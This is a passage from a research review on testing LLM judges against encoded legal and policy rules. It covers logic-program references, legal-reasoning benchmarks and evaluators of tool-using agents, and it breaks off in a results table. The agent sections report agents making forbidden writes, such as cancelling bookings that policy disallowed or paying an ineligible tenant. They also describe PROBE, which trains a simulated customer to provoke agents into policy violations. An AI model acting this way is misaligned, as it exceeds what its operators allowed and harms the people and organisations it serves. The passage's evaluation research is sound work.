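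All of these can express the relocation rule. They differ more when a fact is missing or two rules conflict. Suppose the statute also granted the payment to all tenants over 65 and denied it to all tenants in employer-owned housing, with no provision for tenants in both groups.

| Form | Exceptions | Missing fact | Tenant over 65 in employer housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic program (Prolog) | "unless provable" | counts as false | both verdicts are provable, and a query about one does not reveal the other |
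| Answer set program | "unless provable" | counts as false, unless the encoder allows both values | two answer sets if each rule can yield to the other, none if both are strict |
| Typed relational rules with a solver | "and not" in a formula | can stay unknown while the solver tries both values | the solver reports a contradiction and can identify the two rules |
| Ordinary code | `if` statements | whatever the programmer chose | the rule that runs first wins |

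Counting a missing fact as false can help or hurt a tenant, depending on the fact. If Ana's file doesn't record why she fell behind, the Prolog program denies her payment. If it doesn't record the arrears at all, the program approves it. The convention also treats the list of rules as complete. A program that contains every route to citizenship in one Act will classify anyone who meets none of them as a non-citizen, even if the legislature didn't mean the list to be exhaustive. A program can avoid counting missing facts as false by asking the user for them or by reporting the gap, as the immigration programs in DeonticBench do by printing "Lack of information" when a condition has no definition.

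The ability to return several answers is an advantage when rules conflict. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, encoded an airline's baggage policy as an answer set program, and it returned more than one answer set for 94 of 300 queries. The policy includes a free bag but doesn't say which bag is free when a passenger's bags have different weights, and the choice can change the fee. Nair and colleagues told the solver to pick the cheapest option. That may well be what the airline does, but it is an interpretation, and an `if` statement would have built one in without anyone noticing. If the policy really doesn't settle the question, a test of an LLM judge should keep all the answer sets and treat each answer as defensible.

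Typed relational rules separate reading from deciding more strictly. In Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, a system that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's policy, one rule flags contracts that define confidential information too broadly. In simplified form, it reads:

(covers written information and not requires marking) or (covers oral information and not requires written confirmation) or waives marking

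A language model answers one true-or-false question for each of the five conditions, with evidence from the contract, and a solver combines the answers to decide whether the contract complies. The system has no separate value for a condition the contract doesn't mention. A "no" to "does the agreement require marking?" could mean that the contract rejects marking or that it doesn't mention it. Both give the same result under this rule, but the difference might matter under another.

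Ordinary code is most convenient when a policy involves counting or several stages. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) converts policies into Python programs. One of its policies requires a chatbot to pass a customer to a human after the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. A small language model judges whether each message repeats an earlier one, and the Python code counts the repeats. This makes the program flexible, but its verdict depends on the model's answers. The program becomes a rule reference only when people or reliable records supply those answers instead.

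For most tests of LLM judges, a logic program or an answer set program seems the best starting point. Its clauses can follow the structure of the statute, and an answer set program can also expose ambiguities that the person encoding the statute missed.

### How often language models write the wrong rules

DeonticBench, the largest set of examples, has 6,232 questions about US income tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Of these, 5,314 are about housing. In its Prolog workflow, a model reads the rules and the facts and writes a program containing both, which a Prolog system then runs.

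Dou and colleagues tested models on hard subsets of the questions, made up of those on which at least one of six attempts by three strong models had failed. For tax amounts, the best program-writing model got about 46% right, but this isn't its typical accuracy because the questions were selected for difficulty. Most of the models also date from 2025 or earlier, though the way the programs failed probably still applies. Many ran normally and returned a wrong answer, which is harder to catch than a crash.

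For questions that three OpenAI models failed on every attempt, the researchers compared the models' programs with the benchmark's own reference programs. The figures below are for models that saw no worked examples:

| Questions | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Wrong calculation | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 35% | 52% | 13% | none |
| Tax, yes or no | 47% | 42% | 12% | none |
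| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing law | 93.5% | none | none | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | none | none | 22.7% |

In housing and immigration law, the models mostly applied the wrong provision or misread the criteria. A reviewer who only looks for coding errors would miss most of these failures.

Including worked examples in the prompt can greatly raise or lower accuracy. With sample programs, o3 rose from 18.5% to 90.8% on baggage fees but fell from 44.4% to 15.2% on tax amounts. Writing a program was also sometimes worse than answering directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 41.2% of the tax amounts right when it answered directly and 21.9% when it wrote a program without examples. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models look up provisions as they worked on the same hard subsets. This improved the best results, but weaker models often got worse at numerical tasks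 and used far more tokens.

These models wrote a new program for every question. A rule reference needs one program that works for all of them, which is closer to the design of Nair and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.7 encode each policy once. For each query, another model extracted the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver applied the rules. They compared four extraction models with the same models reading the policy and answering directly:

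| Policy | Encoded rules | Direct answers, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees (300 queries) | 61% to 100% | 1% to 38% |
| Income tax (300) | 31% with every model | 0% to 7% |
| Basketball player transactions (216) | 36% to 50% | 25% to 39% |
| Workplace conduct (300) | 93% to 97% | 95% to 96% |

The baggage program was right on all 300 queries when the best extraction model supplied the facts. The tax program was wrong on more than two thirds of its queries, and all four models had the same scores at each level of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different abilities are unlikely to make the same number of extraction errors at each level, so the fault is almost certainly in the shared program or the list of facts it requests. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs have gaps. Accuracy stayed between 24% and 29% when the tax queries were reworded,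 so an incorrect program can still look very robust to rewording.

They also report that earlier code-based methods reach at most 40% on baggage fees. That number comes from DeonticBench's hard subset without worked examples. The 90.8% that o3 reaches with examples would have been a fairer comparison, so the gap between encoding a policy once and writing code for each query is smaller than it appears.

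With good tests, a model can produce much better encodings. Simpson and colleagues had a model write the rules for nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, and checked them against test cases, typically four to eight per task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracting the facts, the system got 900 of 949 held-out cases right, or 94.8%. Sonnet alone got 871, and Claude Opus 4.7 alone got 879. The gains were clearest on tasks the researchers had picked because they required combining several conditions. On the six tasks they drew at random, the advantage over Sonnet or Opus was not statistically significant. The 49 errors include mistakes in extracting facts as well as in the rules, so the rules alone may have been more accurate than 94.8%.

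PolicyGuard makes a similar comparison on 475 decisions about five real contracts. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 73% to 76% for four ways of prompting the same model directly. Always answering "compliant" would have been right 86.5% of the time, so the F1 for violations is more informative. It was 73.7% for PolicyGuard and about 43% for the best prompt. Almost half of the gain in accuracy came from working out what the policy meant rather than from the formal logic. When the researchers gave the model the original policy along with their clarified version of each rule in plain English, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%.

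PolicyGuard tested each rule by rewriting a compliant passage so that it broke the rule, then checking that the system flagged it. A rule that flags every contract would pass this test, so the test also needs a passage that comes close to breaking the rule but doesn't, like the case of the tenant who owes exactly two months' rent.

SCOPE searches for such cases systematically. One model compares the program with the policy and writes examples on which the two are likely to disagree. A second model labels each example from the policy without seeing the intended answer, and SCOPE keeps the example only if the label matches that answer. Leaving out this step reduced accuracy by about 4 to 6 points on three of four tasks and made no difference on the other. The method would suit building a rule reference, but both roles used Claude Opus 4.8, which could misread a clause the same way twice, so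 a person should label at least some of the examples.

SCOPE's finished programs would not make good references. With a small model answering the questions, they were wrong on 13% to 18% of cases in the three tasks that have one correct label per case. But they were more consistent than two leading reasoning models that read the policy directly. In five runs of the fourth task, the programs changed their verdict at least once on 5% to 7% of cases with two open models, compared with 26% and 37% for the reasoning models.

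### When the reference is wrong

Suppose the person encoding the relocation rule leaves out clause 3. An LLM judge that applies the whole rule then agrees with the reference on 15 of the 16 cases, while a judge that ignores the same clause agrees on all 16, so the test ranks the worse judge first. If an assistant tells Ana that she will get the payment and the better judge accepts the answer, the test wrongly records a false pass.

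This is a particular risk when one model writes the reference and also serves as the judge, because the same misreading can affect both. Such an error could survive in DeonticBench. The model o3 wrote its reference programs, and the researchers kept each program that ran cleanly and returned the known answer. People checked only a sample, and a program can return the right answer to a yes-or-no question after applying the wrong provision. This doesn't affect the benchmark's scores, because the answers don't come from the programs, but anyone who reuses the programs on new facts should check them first.

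The filter also affects which questions remain, because the researchers dropped a question if o3 failed twice. The benchmark includes 5,314 of the 6,853 housing questions in the source set, and the filter may explain some of the missing 22%. A test that keeps only the rules a language model can encode may be easier than the law it represents.

Other errors begin with a choice that nobody recorded. In the immigration data, Dou and colleagues count an appeal as accepted if the appeals office sent it back for another decision. This is a reasonable way to get two labels, but the applicant may still lose, and a judge that treats "accepted" as "approved" will disagree with the reference. In PolicyGuard, the confidentiality rule above originally covered contracts that fail to require marking or written confirmation, and the step that clarifies the rules extended it to contracts that expressly waive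 marking. The addition fits the purpose of the policy, but someone at the company should approve it before a test uses it as the rule.

Malik and colleagues describe two corrections that show how small these errors can be. One was to a question about whether the contract required the parties to mark information as confidential "at the time of disclosure". The policy had no such time limit, so the system could miss a valid marking requirement. The other was to a rule for which the model had answered every question correctly, but the formula combined the answers too broadly. In a third case, lawyers agreed that the rule had worked as written but decided the contract needed no change. The researchers left the rule unchanged and recorded an exception for that contract. A test designer should do the same, since rewriting a rule to fit one disputed case can lead to wrong verdicts in others.

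The facts given to the program can be wrong even if its rules are right. The judge usually reads a description, but the program needs numbers and true-or-false values. In one tax query from Nair and colleagues, the smallest model copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final tax by $1,956. It also classified a flight from Wuhan to Portland as domestic. A designer who controls the test can avoid most of these errors by choosing the coded facts first and writing the description from them. A second person can then code the description without seeing the original values, and any difference will show where the description is unclear.

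Having several people encode the same law independently would show how much the program depends on who writes it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that manual encodings tend to become inconsistent when several analysts work on the same area of law, but they give no figures. SCOPE comes closest to measuring this. Mazza and Levi compiled each policy three times, and with the small model the standard deviation in accuracy was at most 3 points. But the same model wrote all three versions, and programs with equal accuracy can fail on different cases.

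An experiment in which two people encode the same rules should compare their verdicts on described cases as well as their code. They could write the same program for the relocation rules and still disagree about a tenant who missed one payment five months ago, because when they code the tenant's story, one enters the amount of rent owed and the other enters the age of the debt.

A program based on outdated legal text makes errors that tests written for the old version can't detect. If the arrears limit rises to three months and the program still uses two, all six tests in the table above still pass. A test with a tenant who owes two and a half months' rent would reveal the problem, but only if someone knew to add it. Whenever the law changes, someone has to review the program and its tests. The date on each stored verdict shows which cases to run again.

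## Testing judges on written decisions and the reasons given for them

A rule reference that has passed its own tests can also produce the cases for testing a judge. Starting from a clause and working back to the facts is easier than collecting real tenants' stories and running the program on each, because someone would have to code every story, and clauses that affect few tenants would rarely come up.

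### Working backwards from the rule

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a judge applies the late-benefit clause. The steps are:

1. Pick the route to the verdict. The tenant should qualify only because clause 3 excuses the arrears.
2. Find the conditions that this route needs. A, B, C and D must all be true.
3. Choose values that make them true, such as Ana's 24 months, the landlord's written notice, three months' rent owed and a benefit payment that came ten weeks late.
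4. Run the program to confirm that it returns "entitled".
5. Write the story from the values, with the facts but not the conclusions. "The benefit office paid ten weeks late, so Ana could not pay the rent" is fine, but "Ana's arrears are excused" gives the answer away.

To build the legal cases in *HOLogicBench*, a benchmark of reasoning about rules, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose which provisions should apply and which should override others, worked back to the basic facts, and confirmed each outcome with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Five of the ten sets of legal rules are fictional, so models can't answer questions about them from memory. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) uses a similar method for precedents. Its generator samples legal factors for two cases, and its solver works out the correct analysis. *CUTECat* (2024), a tool for laws written in the programming language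 Catala, finds test cases automatically. It runs the program on one input, records which conditions determined the path it took through the code, and solves for inputs that would take a different path.

Generated test sets can contain far more of one answer than the other. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, generated puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. They can combine 474 names and 90 statements to make new puzzles whenever models may have memorised the old ones. But in their harder set the right answer was "yes" only 8.85% of the time, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 91%.

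Balancing the answers isn't enough, as Steging, Renooij and Verheij had found in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021). They repeated a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon on an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The benefit has six conditions, including an age limit that differs by sex and a distance limit that depends on whether the spouse is an in-patient. They generated 2,400 cases from the rule, half of them eligible, and trained small neural networks on them:

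| Test cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated like the training cases | 99% |
| Ineligible people fail exactly one condition | 71% to 73% |
| Only age and sex vary | 50% to 53% |
| Only distance and type of patient vary | 50% |

The networks had hardly learned two of the six conditions, and the overall score hid this because most ineligible people failed several conditions at once. In the original study, ineligible people failed an average of 4.1 conditions, and four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of the cases correctly. Similarly, networks trained on about a third of the possible cases under real rules from Dutch tort law were right 98% to 99% of the time on the general test, but they largely ignored the condition that the harm must be attributable to the person who caused it. These were tiny networks, not LLM judges, but a high overall score can hide a missed condition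 in the same way for any system under test.

### Pairs that differ in one condition

The remedy is to change one condition at a time. For example, Ana's neighbour Ben could have a file identical to hers except that he fell behind on the rent because of a car repair. Ana is entitled and Ben is not, but a judge that ignores D treats them the same.

The judge that ignores D is right in 15 of the 16 possible cases (94%). On 20 pairs like Ana and Ben, it gives both cases in each pair the same verdict, so it gets 20 of the 40 cases right. Choosing pairs at random would rarely expose the mistake, because D changes the correct verdict in only one of the 32 pairs that differ in a single fact.

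Each pair also needs an answer for the LLM judge to grade. If an assistant tells both tenants that they will get the payment, the judge should accept the answer for Ana and reject it for Ben. If the assistant tells both that they won't, the correct grades are reversed. Using both answers shows whether the judge tends to accept good news even when it is wrong.

Ben's story should give a different cause for the arrears rather than omit the cause. If the story gave no cause, the judge would have to decide how to handle a missing fact, which is a separate test.

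The designer also needs control pairs, in which a fact changes but the verdict doesn't. A judge that approves any tenant who mentions the benefit office would get Ana and Ben right. But it would fail on a tenant who fell behind because of a car repair and is still entitled because he owes only one month's rent.

Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of change on 250 cases, using three model configurations that answered questions rather than graded answers. The models got 55% to 58% of the original cases right. When a change to one fact should have altered the answer, they missed the update in 13% to 24% of the cases they had originally got right. When the answer should have stayed the same, they changed it or gave no valid answer in 23% to 34% of cases. They got all three versions right 38% to 48% of the time. Some of the changed answers may be random, since two configurations ran at a setting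 that varies their output and nobody reran the unedited cases for comparison.

Evaluators should report the results for each condition separately. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for the same separation between areas of law, since a model can do well on federal appeal deadlines and badly on state housing law. For the relocation rule, a result of "0 of 20 pairs on the late-benefit clause" is much more useful than "94% overall".

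The judge must not see the reference verdicts, because it could copy them and get every pair right while ignoring D. The designer should present the two cases in separate conversations, because seeing them together would draw the judge's attention to the one sentence that differs.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Matched pairs test verdicts, but tenants also need correct reasons. For example, suppose a tenant had to leave after eight months and had fallen behind on the rent because their benefits arrived late. An assistant that refuses the payment "because of your arrears" gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. The tenant might pay off the debt and apply again, even though the tenancy was too short to qualify.

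Wu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look for errors in a sample of model outputs, and it found faulty reasoning in 12 of the 80 correct answers. A human reviewer checked 64 annotations from the full sample and agreed with 57 of them on whether the output contained an error.

To test whether a judge notices faulty reasoning, a designer needs a reference for the reasons as well as the verdict. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) takes this reference from the court's judgment and compares the model's conclusion with the court's on each issue, down to the date from which interest runs. A designer can also plant the fault. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model write a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then asks an evaluator whether the reasoning is insufficient.

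Deciding what counts as incomplete is harder than it seems, though. In that paper's example, an answer states that 11 is prime because neither 2 nor 3 divides it, and the paper calls this incomplete because the answer should also rule out 5. But checking 2 and 3 is enough, because any composite number up to 11 has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is at most about 3.3. The test would therefore penalize an evaluator that correctly accepted the reasoning.

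### How RGDT-Bench checks reasons

*RGDT-Bench* is the most thorough test so far of whether judges notice missing or faulty reasons. It has 452 source cases in four tracks:

| Track | Cases | Prompts | What the response must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 94 | 94 | a policy question, such as whether a buyer can reclaim VAT |
| Contract | 108 | 324 | two to six conditions about a contract |
| Regulation | 132 | 132 | one to seven conditions in an administrative rule |
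| Transaction | 118 | 354 | whether a basketball transaction complies with the league's rules |

The contract and transaction cases each appear in three versions with different amounts of surrounding text, which brings the total to 904 prompts. Six open-weight models answered every prompt 16 times, giving 86,784 responses. Each response has a reasoning trace (the model's written working) and a one-line final decision.

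The *warrant* is the stated grounds that connect the rules and facts to the decision. For each case, a *reference warrant* records the required judgments, the rules and evidence that support them, and how they combine into a decision. A response has to pass five checks:

- Rule use: each judgment relies on the rules that govern it.
- Condition: the response states every required judgment, and each one matches the reference.
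- Evidence: the facts in the case support each judgment.
- Aggregation: the response explains how all the required judgments lead to the decision.
- Outcome: the final decision is correct.

Each check R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Some cases have several acceptable reference warrants, so completeness W is the best result over all of them:

W = max over w of [R_rule(w) × R_condition(w) × R_evidence(w) × R_aggregation(w) × R_outcome(w)]

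The product is 1 only if the response passes all five checks against the same reference warrant w, so a response can't pass by combining the evidence from one warrant with the rules from another.

A deterministic program can't parse a rambling reasoning trace, so the labelling has two stages. First, GPT-5.6 Sol extracts the trace's claims about rules, conditions, evidence and how they combine. Its input excludes the reference and the separate final decision, which reduces the risk that it will fill gaps in the reasoning. A deterministic program then compares the extracted claims and the final decision with the reference. This produced labels for 86,435 responses. The benchmark excludes the rest, because a failure to extract claims doesn't show that the response lacked them.

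### What the models left out

The benchmark's main measure is the share of correct answers with an incomplete warrant:

| Model | Correct answers | Incomplete warrants among correct answers | The same, ignoring aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
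| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Average | 69.4% | 40.2% | 35.7% |

The weakest model raises the average to 40.2%, while the rate for the stronger models is about a quarter. Problems with rule use made up 36% of the failures, followed by evidence (25%), aggregation (23%) and conditions (15%). More than a third of the incomplete warrants failed at least two of these checks.

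The original instructions didn't ask for every ground, so the models may have left out steps they could easily have supplied. The researchers tested this by asking for every condition, rule, piece of evidence and step. The average gap fell by only two points when the models answered in prose and by 1.3 points when they filled in set fields.

### How the judges did

The researchers then gave eighteen existing evaluators the prompt, the reasoning trace and the final decision, without the reference. Fifteen were LLM judges:

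- GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash
- five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters
- both gpt-oss models and both DeepSeek models from the table above
- two Llama models

The others were Skywork-Reward-V2, dORM and TRM, which are reward models and return a score without written instructions. The list includes no Claude model and not GPT-6 Astra either.

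On all answers, right and wrong, GPT-6.1 Sol was best at telling complete warrants from incomplete ones, with an AUROC of 70.5%. But the warrant for a wrong answer counts as incomplete by definition, so a judge can do fairly well just by spotting wrong answers. On the 2,720 correct answers in the test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came first with only 57.26%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 56.0%. Guessing gives 50%. The DeepSeek model is old and otherwise weak, so its first place suggests that the order of the judges here doesn't mean much.

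The judges also passed most of the incomplete warrants. GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 96% of the complete warrants and 91% of the incomplete ones. This is partly because of where the researchers set the pass mark. They chose it using right and wrong answers together, so it may be too lenient for correct answers alone. The pass mark can't explain the AUROC of 57%, though, because AUROC doesn't depend on it.

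Finally, the researchers trained a reward model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, on the benchmark's labels. It reached 69.24% on correct answers, compared with 58.87% for the same model trained only to predict whether the answer was correct, so the labels about reasons helped. However, the model trained on the benchmark's labels detected only a third of the incomplete warrants. When it picked the best of 16 responses, 60.7% of its picks had complete warrants, compared with 59.5% for the model trained only on correctness, and the uncertainty interval for that difference includes zero.

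### Complete is stricter than sufficient

A response can fail the benchmark even when its argument is sound. In one contract case, the rule requires a negative decision if the contract contradicts at least one of three conditions. The response was correct about all three and answered "negative" because the contract contradicted one of them. The checking program marked the warrant incomplete because the response didn't explain the role of the other two conditions in the decision.

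Dropping the aggregation check lowers the average gap from 40.2% to 35.7%, so that check alone accounts for about 11% of the incomplete warrants. The strict standard has other effects too, since the condition check still fails a response that stops after finding a decisive condition, and the rule-use check may fail one that applies a rule sensibly without making the link clear.

Wu and colleagues instead use a program that lists every minimal set of steps sufficient to establish the answer, and a response can follow any of them. For a tenant with an eight-month tenancy and unexcused arrears, either fact would be enough to justify refusal. Accepting either reason seems the better standard for a letter to a tenant. Full coverage makes more sense for a case file that someone else will review, since a reviewer who disagrees about the arrears will want to know whether the tenancy was long enough.

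The judges' instructions explained that a valid argument could still fail for lack of coverage, so they weren't applying a looser standard by default. The researchers didn't rescore the judges without the aggregation check, but a rough calculation can estimate how much its strictness lowered their scores. If 11% of the incomplete warrants in the test fail only on aggregation, and the best judge can't tell them from complete ones, leaving them out would raise its AUROC from 57% to about 58%. If the judge had ranked all of them above the complete warrants, leaving them out would raise it to 64%.

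A judge also has to work out which grounds the reference requires. The contract prompts list the conditions, and most judges did best on that track, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.9%. On regulations, where the judge has to find the conditions in the rule text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8%, worse than guessing. Some of the judges' errors may therefore come from not knowing which grounds the marking scheme requires, rather than from misjudging the reasoning. The trained reward model could learn the scheme from thousands of labelled examples from the same four tracks, which may explain part of its lead.

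### How good are the labels?

The labels depend on how a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each trace. If it overlooks a claim, the checking program counts that claim as missing. To measure such errors, three senior legal professionals independently reviewed 720 responses, chosen to balance the tracks and models and to include every test case. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label on 627 responses (87.08%), with a kappa of 0.739.

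Agreement was lower on responses with correct answers, where it matters most. The other 144 responses in the sample had wrong answers and are incomplete under both sets of labels, so all 93 disagreements were about the 576 with correct answers. Agreement on those was 84%, a kappa of roughly 0.67. It also varied by track, from 79% on transactions to 98% on contracts. Judges may have done better on contracts partly because the labels there are cleaner.

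The reviewers saw the reference warrant, so they mainly checked whether the response met it rather than whether it was the right standard. They could flag a faulty reference, and none remained flagged after a second review of 104 responses that had no settled label at first. But the contract track comes from ContractNLI, where Wang and colleagues' stricter definitions changed 109 labels. Some of its reference judgments may rest on the same unstated assumptions, and reviewers who work from the reference could easily share them.

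Label errors pull a judge's AUROC towards 50%. If 16% of the labels are wrong in each group and the errors are unrelated to the judge's scores, a true AUROC of 61% would appear as 57%, and a perfect judge would get about 84%. Adding the first adjustment for aggregation raises the estimate of the best judge's true AUROC to about 62%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that its poor result is mostly real.

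The researchers could check this directly by rescoring the eighteen evaluators on the human labels, but they rescored only the reward models they had trained. The one trained on warrants scored 66.84% on the 576 correct answers, and the one trained on correctness scored 53.08%. The benefit of training on reasons therefore does not come only from learning the extraction model's tendencies.

In one of the benchmark's examples, three judges made an error that neither strictness nor noisy labels can explain. A rule requires that a disabled veteran was treated and probably discharged because of the disability. The case states that the applicant's father served in the army and lost a leg, but it doesn't mention treatment or discharge. The model wrote "He lost a leg, likely discharged" and then correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient because the treatment was unknown. The judges put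 the probability that the warrant was complete at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98, although the model had no evidence for its claim about the discharge.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two roles in the study offer a clue to what the judges lack. In one role, it extracted claims from responses, a program compared them with the reference, and legal professionals mostly accepted the resulting labels. In the other, it judged the same kind of response in one step without the reference and scored 54.6%. It could evidently read the reasoning well enough, so the difference must come from the reference, from splitting the task into small questions, or from both. The study doesn't test them separately.

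## Testing judges of agents that must follow a policy

So far the LLM judge has graded text, but many AI systems also act. An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, such as a program that cancels a booking or sends a payment. Suppose a housing office connects an agent to its payment system. Ben, who owes three months' rent because of a car repair, asks for the relocation payment and says he qualifies. The agent replies politely and pays him. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong, but the payment system now contains a payment that is not allowed under the rule reference.

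An agent's tools often don't stop it from breaking policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Some of its tools for changing the database run whenever the request is well formed, even if the company's policy forbids the change. In 78% of the airline failures in the study, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

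A tool call that changes the database is called a *write*. The log records which tool the agent called, for which booking and when, so a program can compare the call with the policy without interpreting prose. An LLM judge usually gets only a transcript of the conversation, sometimes with the tool calls included, and has to work out what happened and whether the policy allowed it.

### Four evaluators on the same episodes

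Sungbin Im compared these approaches in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. The study covers 2,160 tau2-bench episodes, each of which is one customer's conversation from start to finish. They come from 24 runs of each of 90 tasks, 50 for the airline and 40 for the shop, with GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. Im scored every episode in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key.
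- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript, including tool calls and their results, and returns pass or fail.
- The same judge does this with the full policy document in its prompt.
- A simple program, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, compares two facts: whether the answer key expects a write, and whether the log contains one.

The judge without the policy graded each episode twice and gave the same verdict both times 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

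To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Their first answers to these questions agreed on 84%, 65% and 75% of episodes. They then narrowed the policy question to whether the *final* state complied, so that mistakes the agent had corrected would not count against it, and answered it again. Agreement on that question rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31. They settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting.

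### Eleven forbidden writes

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a write that it should have refused to make, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Because the study had shortened long transcripts, Im repeated the test with complete ones and added two stronger judges:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
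|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The 53 wrong decisions include the forbidden writes, writes that the agent should have made but didn't, and writes with the wrong content or timing. An episode is fully correct if all three labels are "yes".

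Eleven episodes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. For a result of 11 out of 11, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 100%. The lower end is the rate p at which a judge would pass 11 forbidden writes in a row 2.5% of the time (p¹¹ = 0.025). For GPT-5.6 Sol's 6 out of 11, the interval is 23% to 83%. Both intervals assume a random sample of independent episodes. Im chose the 120 episodes partly by how the evaluators had disagreed, and some episodes share a task, so the real uncertainty is greater.

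The definition of a forbidden write also guaranteed the boundary evaluator's perfect score. An episode counts as a forbidden write if the annotators found the decision wrong and the agent made a write where the answer key expected none. The evaluator flags every episode that meets the second condition, so it could not have missed any of the 11.

The 53 wrong decisions make a fairer comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of them and the boundary evaluator caught 24, though the judge also marked more of the fully correct episodes as failures. The difference in their overall agreement with the annotators was not statistically significant. Most of the boundary evaluator's misses (25 of 29) were episodes in which the agent was right to make a write but got its content or timing wrong, which a program that only checks whether a write happened can't detect.

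It also needs an answer key, which a deployed service doesn't have. Im suggests specifying in advance whether each type of request should lead to a write. This works for questions about baggage allowances, which should never lead to a write, but not for cancellations, which the policy allows or forbids depending on facts such as when the customer booked. The office that paid Ben has the same problem, since some tenants who ask for the payment should get it. A rule reference could provide the answers by calculating from the facts in the database whether a write is allowed.

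### What the policy document changed

None of the four evaluators beat a baseline that always answers "compliant" on policy compliance. Part of the reason may be the labels, since the two annotators often disagreed about compliance. Two of the evaluators also weren't designed to measure compliance. The boundary evaluator never reads the policy, and the benchmark's scoring only compares results with the answer key.

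When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. Its agreement with the compliance labels fell from 60% to 46%, far below the 69% it would have scored by always answering "compliant". Im concludes that the policy made the judge stricter without making it more discriminating, and the counts support this. Without the policy, the judge failed 64% of the episodes with wrong decisions and 20% of the fully correct ones, a gap of 44 points. With the policy, it failed 96% and 73%, a gap of 23 points.

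Some of those 40 failures may still have been reasonable readings of the policy. The annotators looked at the final state, but the policy also contains rules about procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used LLM judges to check tau2-bench runs against rules extracted from the agents' instructions. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect benchmark score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the airline's instructions forbid.

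A judge that applied such rules literally would fail many episodes with good outcomes. That rule probably doesn't explain Im's result, because GPT-4.1 broke it only 29 times in Sharma and colleagues' data, while Claude broke it 449 times. Im has published the judges' outputs, so other researchers could check what the 40 failures were about. They should also try other versions of the policy text, since *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a judge that reversed its verdict on the same agent run when the policy was only reworded.

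### A judge that found too many violations

The judge in *PROBE* had the opposite problem to GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers trained a model to pose as a customer and provoke policy violations by a flight-booking agent. Programs checked 16 of the agent's 20 policies during training, and an LLM judge helped to score the other four:

- mention premium options when they are available
- suggest a round trip when a return seems plausible
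- get explicit confirmation before any action that changes a booking
- never reveal internal pricing codes

For each policy, the judge received its text, the relevant part of the conversation and evidence from the tool calls. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 instances by hand and disagreed on only one. The other 207 give this table:

| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
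| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

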